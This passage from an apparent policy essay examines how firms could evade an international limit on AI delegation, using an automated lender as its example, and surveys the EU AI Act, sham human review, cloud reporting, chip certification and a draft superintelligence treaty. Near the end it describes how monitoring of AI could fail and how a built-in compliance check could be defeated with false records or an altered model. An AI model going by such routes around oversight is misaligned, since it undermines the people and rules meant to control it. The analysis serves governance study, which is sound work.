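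A similar question is open for AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is uncertain whether that law covers training outside the EU. An agreement on delegation would need to specify where a decision takes place. Otherwise the lender could argue that its AI agents make their decisions in the country that hosts the server, and that the website only reports them to applicants.

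Large companies have withdrawn or delayed products more visibly than they have evaded rules. Apple and Meta held back AI products from Europe in 2024, blaming its rules, though Apple released most of its features there the next year. Lancieri and colleagues also cite Google and Meta as having left China over censorship, which is a simplification, since China blocked Facebook in 2009. Google tried something closer to evasion in 2010 by sending mainland users to its uncensored Hong Kong site, which China later blocked too.

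A haven's incentives change if companies can influence its laws by sharing their savings with it. Ireland gained well-paid jobs and exports from technology companies, and Lancieri and colleagues argue that this encouraged it to lower taxes and regulatory demands further while the harm fell on other EU countries. A fully automated lender brings hardly any jobs, so it would have to offer a haven fees or taxes instead. That suits a small state that relies on income from company registrations better than a larger one that wants employment.

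### Threats to leave, and what followed

Some writers believe that strict rules would drive AI abroad, as they did ships. The July 2025 Human Progress essay *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* says the American share of world shipping capacity fell from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%, and raises the question of whether licensing AI would have the same result. It names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as flags of convenience for AI start-ups.

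The shipping history shows that an industry can leave a rich country almost completely. But the essay mostly praises these four countries for low taxes, easy company formation and public support, which would attract start-ups with or without American licensing. Estonia is an odd choice of haven from AI rules, because the EU's AI Act applies there. The shipping comparison may be stronger for a limit on delegation than for licensing, because shipowners left largely to avoid paying American crews, and a rule that requires human reviewers also makes firms pay for labour.

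Trade groups make similar predictions. The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* warns that capital and talent will migrate if the United States copies the EU's digital rules. In a Tech Nation survey cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders can consider a move without making one, so the survey is weak evidence of how many will leave.

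The best-known threat came from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and later that year it announced an office in Dublin. The act became law in 2024, and OpenAI still serves European customers. In 2025 Anthropic warned the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas if they couldn't get enough electricity. It has since rented large amounts of compute in Memphis.

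These cases suggest that firms leave less often than they threaten to. But lawmakers may have softened the rules in response to the threats, and more firms might have left if they hadn't. European companies used fears about international competition to shape the AI Act while officials were drafting it. In California, OpenAI warned in 2024 that a proposed safety law would make engineers and entrepreneurs leave the state, and the governor vetoed the bill. California passed a milder law in 2025 and the leading developers stayed, but nobody knows what they would have done under the vetoed bill. Britain also delayed an AI bill, partly for fear of discouraging investment.

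If a firm's threat to relocate persuades a government not to adopt a rule, the firm stays and the effect doesn't appear in counts of relocations. Governments may lose more protection this way than when firms actually move.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri replies that good regulation often helps companies. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, those that took part raised about 15% more money. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

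China provides a more direct test of how companies respond to licensing. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it, yet 346 generative AI services had registered under the Chinese system by March 2025. These companies had good reason to wait because their customers were in China, but a developer that sold mostly to foreigners might have moved.

Abiri's reply works better for licensing than for a limit on delegation. A licence can reassure investors and customers, and a regulator can speed up the process, but human review takes labour however well officials design the rule. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm, and cites estimates that American banking law after the 2008 crisis added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. Many small banks responded by dropping mortgages or credit lines. Small lenders under a limit on delegation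 might likewise stop making the loans that need the most review.

### How much leakage would be too much?

Whether a leakage rate of 30% is tolerable depends on how the harm arises. An agreement to prevent unfair loan refusals still keeps 70% of its benefit at that rate. But if the harm is an AI agent helping someone release a dangerous virus, one unsupervised agent in one haven could be enough to cause it.

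The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the underlying distinction for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they help to pay. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compares three rules for how individual efforts combine. Suppose nine countries each provide 10 units of protection and a tenth provides none:

- Under the summation rule, everyone gets the total, which is 90.
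- Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest contribution, which is 0.
- Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest contribution, which is 10.

Scott Barrett applies similar categories to international agreements in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting carbon emissions follows the summation rule fairly closely. Eradicating smallpox followed the weakest-link rule, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it.

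Hirshleifer finds that voluntary contributions fall short by much less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because each member knows that its own failure would ruin the result for everyone, including itself. This is encouraging for dangers that every country fears, but less so if a haven earns money from automation and doesn't believe it would share in the harm.

Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, could follow either pattern. It may grow with the total amount of automation, so that every job and decision that stays with people preserves some of their influence. In that case, an agreement that cut unapproved automation by 40 units would still slow disempowerment if 20 units reappeared abroad, because total automation would be 20 units lower.

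On the other reading, one defector can undo the agreement through competition. Suppose a large country automates its companies, government and armed forces without limits and becomes much richer and stronger than its rivals. Other countries may have to abandon the limit to defend themselves, even if leakage had been low until then. The 20 units would matter much more if they were in one country's army than if they were spread across lenders on ten islands.

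The first reading seems better for small havens, because a few thousand automated lenders in the Cayman Islands would not force France to automate its ministries. The second is more convincing for the United States or China. If either stayed outside the agreement, its rivals could feel compelled to copy it even if no firm moved there, so a low leakage rate would offer little reassurance.

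## Can a rule follow automation across a border?

A rule can follow a lender abroad if it depends on where the borrowers live, because they stay when the lender moves. The EU already applies its AI law to some foreign companies in this way. Officials would still have to find out whether a person had really reviewed a loan refusal, which is much harder than finding out where the borrower lives. The most detailed drafts of international AI agreements also put pressure on countries that don't join, but they cover chips and the training of new models, so the lender could keep automating its loan decisions.

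### Four connecting factors

| What the rule covers | What the lender could do to escape | What officials must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Companies incorporated in a party | Transfer the business to a foreign company | The company register |
| Servers in a party | Rent a server in a non-party | Where each decision was computed |
| Companies that a party's residents control or profit from | Hide the owners, or have them emigrate | The real owners and the contracts that pay them |
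| Decisions about a party's residents | Stop serving them, or fake the review | Who or what made each decision |

The lender could easily escape a rule that covered only domestic companies or servers. A rule about servers is also harder to check, because cloud companies may shift jobs between data centres to balance the load, so even the lender may not know which country handled a particular loan application.

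A rule based on control or profit would catch owners who reincorporate abroad but stay at home. Suppose two founders in a party state own the lender, and the rule covers companies in which residents hold more than half the shares. The founders could escape the rule by selling 60% to a friendly foundation in the Cayman Islands, and still take nearly all the profit by charging the lender a software fee. The rule therefore has to cover profit as well as shares, and officials need to see both contracts and shareholder lists.

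A rule based on where a firm's owners live does not cover foreign-owned competitors, which could take the lender's customers without anyone moving. Its main advantage is that it covers a firm whose agents trade on the firm's own account. Such a firm has no customers whose location could bring it under the rule, but its owners' residence could.

A rule about borrowers applies equally to domestic and foreign lenders. A lender needs each applicant's address to fetch a credit record, so it can't easily claim not to know where the applicant lives. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a similar dispute over Illinois's biometric privacy law. Google argued that the law did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from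 the state.

An agreement could use several factors at once, but two countries might then claim jurisdiction over the same loan. If a French company lends to a Canadian, France could demand a review because of the lender and Canada because of the borrower. Unless each country accepted the other's review, two people would have to read the same file.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign companies

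The EU's AI Act combines several connecting factors. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it covers companies in the EU that use AI systems. It also covers foreign providers (companies that develop a system and offer it under their own name) and foreign deployers (companies that use one) if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If the lender moved its company and server out of the EU and its agents then refused an applicant in Lyon, the Act would still apply.

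The EU added the output rule to prevent circumvention of the Act. Recital 22 in the Act's introduction, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, gives the example of an EU company that sends lawfully collected data to a foreign contractor. The contractor runs an AI system abroad and returns only the result. A rule based only on the system's location would not apply, because nobody has sold or used the system in the EU. The output rule should also cover a lender that stays in the EU and buys its credit decisions from a provider in a haven.

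But the recital is narrower than the article. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), from the law firm White & Case, notes that the recital refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, while the article requires only that someone uses it there. Suppose a Brazilian company scores a tenant for a landlord in São Paulo, and the tenant later shows the score to a landlord in Lisbon. The article might cover the company, but the recital's wording would not. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't treat them as binding, so the company couldn't be sure that the Act didn't apply to it.

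Foreign providers of high-risk systems must also appoint a representative in the EU, which gives officials someone to contact. The highest fines, which are for banned practices, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is more. A large company with European customers has good reason to pay, but a small lender with no assets in Europe might ignore the fine and the representative requirement.

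The Act also requires less than the hypothetical agreement. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, but it doesn't require a person to approve each refusal. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for credit systems now start in December 2027, so nobody can yet know how well officials will enforce them abroad.

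### Human review in name only

Yew and her co-authors study what they call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They identify three kinds under the AI Act. A company might arrange its business to fall outside the Act, claim an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or get its system into a category with lighter duties. Most of the possibilities they describe are predictions, because in 2025 the Act was too new for much evidence and no court had interpreted it.

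The predictions have precedents. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption.

Companies could add people to an automated process for the same reason. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a company might have an employee approve the output and argue that the system only advises. If the employee is abroad, the company could argue that a human decision entered the EU but the AI output did not. Yew and colleagues think the anti-circumvention recital may not settle this, because it also refers to the output of an AI system.

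The argument that a credit system only advises seems weak, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness, whether or not a person makes the final decision. But sham review would be a more serious problem for an agreement on AI delegation, because human approval is all that agreement would require.

EU data-protection law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit bureau SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores, while banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An agreement could use a similar test, so that a person's signature wouldn't count as a human decision if they nearly always followed the AI system. This would be a little unfair to a lender whose staff followed the system because it was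 nearly always right.

A narrow definition would have the opposite effect. Yew and colleagues mention that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed policies covering AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Under such a definition, the lender could say that the reviewer who clicks "approve" every ten seconds is in control.

Officials could test reviewers directly, much as airport security software shows staff fake images of weapons to check that they are paying attention. Suppose the lender's system had to slip five obviously mistaken refusals into a reviewer's queue. A reviewer who catches 80% of such mistakes would miss all five only about once in 3,000 tests:

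0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

A reviewer who approves everything would miss every planted file. But the test needs access to the lender's software and works only if the lender can't recognise the planted files. It might also show that honest reviewers catch few mistakes, since people tend to rely too much on AI advice. Requiring the lender to employ more reviewers wouldn't solve that problem.

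### When a large market's rules spread

Foreign companies sometimes follow a large market's rules everywhere, even where no law requires it. David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), and Anu Bradford described the EU's version in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). For example, many products sold across the United States carry a cancer warning that only California requires, because a separate production line for California would cost more than the extra labels.

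*A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, a student paper by Josephson, applies Bradford's five conditions to AI. The market must be too large to abandon, and its government must want strict rules and be able to enforce them. Companies must also be unable to escape a rule by moving whatever it covers. Finally, offering one version of a product everywhere must be cheaper than making a separate one for the strict market.

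A rule about borrowers in a large group of countries could meet the first four conditions, but it would probably fail the last. The lender can ask which country each applicant lives in and send a reviewer only the files the rule covers. If half its applicants lived outside the group, it would need seven or eight reviewers instead of fifteen. Apple and Meta showed how easy such separation is by withholding AI products from Europe alone.

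Rules about how developers build a model are more likely to spread, because developers would rather not train a second one. Josephson puts the chance of this at about 80% for safety rules that apply to models trained on Californians' personal data, since developers can't easily remove that data. For rules based on the amount of computing used in training, the estimate is 20%, partly because a developer could save a copy of the model before the rule applied. These estimates are one student's guesses, but the reasoning about separate versions seems right, so human review would mostly protect people in the countries that require it.

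### One authority for the whole group

Bank supervisors responded to BCCI by making one authority responsible for each group. An agreement on AI delegation could do the same by naming the regulator in the country where the lender's managers work, wherever its company and server are. That regulator would collect the accounts from the company's country and the machine logs from the server's country. Other parties to the agreement could refuse the lender a licence if no regulator had accepted responsibility for it.

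EU data-protection law has a similar arrangement for companies with offices in several member states. Ireland takes the lead for many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, and critics have accused it of being too lenient. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, a joint European board overruled Ireland, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. A lead regulator for AI would need a similar check, especially if its country earned money from the companies it supervised.

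This would do little about a lender based entirely in countries that are not parties, because no haven has to accept the role. The parties could still require such a lender to set up a local company before serving their residents. To be much more than a mailing address, that company would need access to the group's logs and the power to stop its agents.

### Reports from cloud companies

Automatic exchange of information worked because banks already knew how much money their customers had. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a similar role for companies that rent out computing power. They could keep records of their customers, verify who they are and what kind of work they run, and cut off those that break the rules. They would also help protect AI models from theft. The paper compares this role to that of airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them.

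According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud companies can already see billing details and basic technical data about how customers use their chips. They could probably learn to use this information to tell training from inference and measure how much computing a job takes. To see finer details, such as what data a developer trained on, they would currently need access to the customer's code and data.

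A cloud company could report the lender's name, the location of the server and perhaps the 200 million tokens the lender processes each day. It could not report whether a person approved the refusals, because approval happens in the lender's software. Unlike the bank in Jersey, which has the information the French tax office wants, the cloud company lacks the information a delegation regulator wants. Its reports would be more useful as a list of foreign firms to investigate.

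The paper also focuses on much larger customers, the developers of the most advanced models. Its main example is a 2023 executive order by President Biden that called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if such a rule returned, the lender could rent its one server from a local company in the haven.

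### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed putting pressure on havens themselves. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, for meeting common standards of AI oversight. Countries could then ban imports made using AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

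This would help with the chair from the previous section, because a customs officer can check whether it came from a certified country. But a ban would also block furniture from a careful maker whose government has failed certification. And a certificate only shows that a country has suitable laws and inspectors, so some unapproved decisions would still get through.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material depend on inspections. Participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international agency had found it compliant with safety and security standards. A country found noncompliant could apply again after improving.

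Belfield expects countries with strict rules to refuse chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts them. Only a few countries would need to cooperate, because the critical suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most electronics would be unaffected, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips. Stockpiling wouldn't help a haven for long, since newer chips soon make older ones uncompetitive.

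That last point applies to frontier developers but hardly to the lender, which could sort loan applications on an old server for years. The standards also address a different danger, so Argentina could supervise the training of advanced models well enough to be certified and still let companies run without anyone approving their decisions.

### What a superintelligence treaty would do to non-parties

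*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aims to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. It would be led by the United States and China, and would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, a little below what some leading open models needed in 2025, and require approval for those above 10²².

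Parties would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspectors. The lender's server could exceed this threshold with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which have roughly the computing power of 18 H100s.

Non-parties would face several kinds of pressure:

- Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them.
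- Parties would help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop them from developing superintelligence.
- If there was credible evidence of such development, a party could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy the hardware.

The draft would also apply the last of these to parties. It relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but many lawyers would dispute that this right covers an attack on a data centre before anyone has built the dangerous system.

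A company from a non-party country could still rent chips in a party country, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues mention that parties could also ban this, along with online access to AI models, but they leave such a ban out of the main text. Inspectors would check that the rented chips were running an existing model and not training a new one. The lender only runs an existing model, so it would pass the inspection even if no person had ever read a refusal.

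The draft could still be a model for an agreement on delegation, because it makes access to chips a reward for joining. That reward would matter to Kazakhstan, which wants large data centres full of Nvidia hardware, but much less to a small state that only registers companies, since the lender could put its server somewhere else.

### Overreach and the cost to small countries

A government that regulates foreign companies may interfere with other states' right to make their own laws. The objection is strongest against rules based on ownership. If a French investor owned a lender in Kenya, an ownership rule would let France decide how a Kenyan company treats Kenyan borrowers. A rule based on where the borrower lives intrudes less, because it doesn't restrict how the lender treats anyone else, and countries already expect foreign companies to obey local law when they sell to local people.

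Conflicts would remain even then, because a haven might forbid the lender to hand its logs to a foreign regulator. The lender would then have to break one country's law or stop serving residents of the regulator's country. The parties could reduce such conflicts by covering only lenders that deliberately seek their residents as customers, along the lines of the AI Act's recital, but people who found a foreign lender by themselves would lose some protection.

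Small countries have a different complaint, because they may need foreign investment more than they fear automated loan refusals, and larger states would probably write the certification standards. Belfield accepts that the Secure Chips Agreement could seem to divide countries unfairly into those allowed to have a technology and those that are not. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many AI chips, might particularly resent it.

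The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, publishes a grey list of countries with weak controls. An IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimates that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A similar list for AI could hurt a poor country that had the right laws but too few inspectors to enforce them.

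Certification could also help small countries, as the White list helps ship registers that want to attract careful owners. The parties could pay for inspectors, give new members several years to comply and let them vote on the standards. They would have less reason to be patient with a rich haven that could afford inspectors but chose not to hire them.

### Small deployments and large states

Officials are unlikely to find most small lenders by monitoring computers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to monitor all inference, because inspectors would need to know about every running copy of a model. They are more hopeful about tracking chips, which come from few factories, but a list of chips doesn't show what decisions the chips are used to make.

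Heavier fines can't fully make up for weak detection. Escaping review saves the lender $900,000 a year. If officials catch one offender in three, a $2.7 million fine cancels the expected gain. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to be $18 million, nine times the lender's annual earnings from its home borrowers before the cost of review. The lender would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so threatening a larger fine would add little.

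Officials can also check for human review without examining the computer. They can apply for loans themselves and time the refusals. If a refusal arrives in thirty seconds, nobody spent fifteen minutes on the file. The lender could delay its answers, so officials should also ask for payroll records. Its 450 daily reviews require fifteen people's time, and a lender that pays fifteen people without having them review files has already lost the saving that made evasion worthwhile. It might hire them more cheaply abroad, which the agreement would have to allow or forbid. Employees can also report sham review, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to help check many kinds of agreement.

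Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. The lender's agent might then hold back a loan rejection until it had a record that a person had approved the rejection. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A lender could still give the agent a false record, or use a published model that someone had altered to skip this check.

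Large states may exempt themselves. DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act* notes that the EU's law excludes military and national security uses, where losing human control could be among the most serious. The draft superintelligence treaty has a similar weakness. Every member of its executive council must agree to an inspection of a suspected site, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own facilities.

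Scher and colleagues would partly compensate by having the two countries watch each other with their own intelligence services. That may reassure the United States and China, but Kenya has no satellites that could check on either. An exemption for the armed forces also does little harm to loan applicants if it covers only weapons, not everything a defence ministry buys. It does much more harm if the aim is to stop countries from automating their governments and armies to keep up with each other, because it then exempts the activities that most need a limit.
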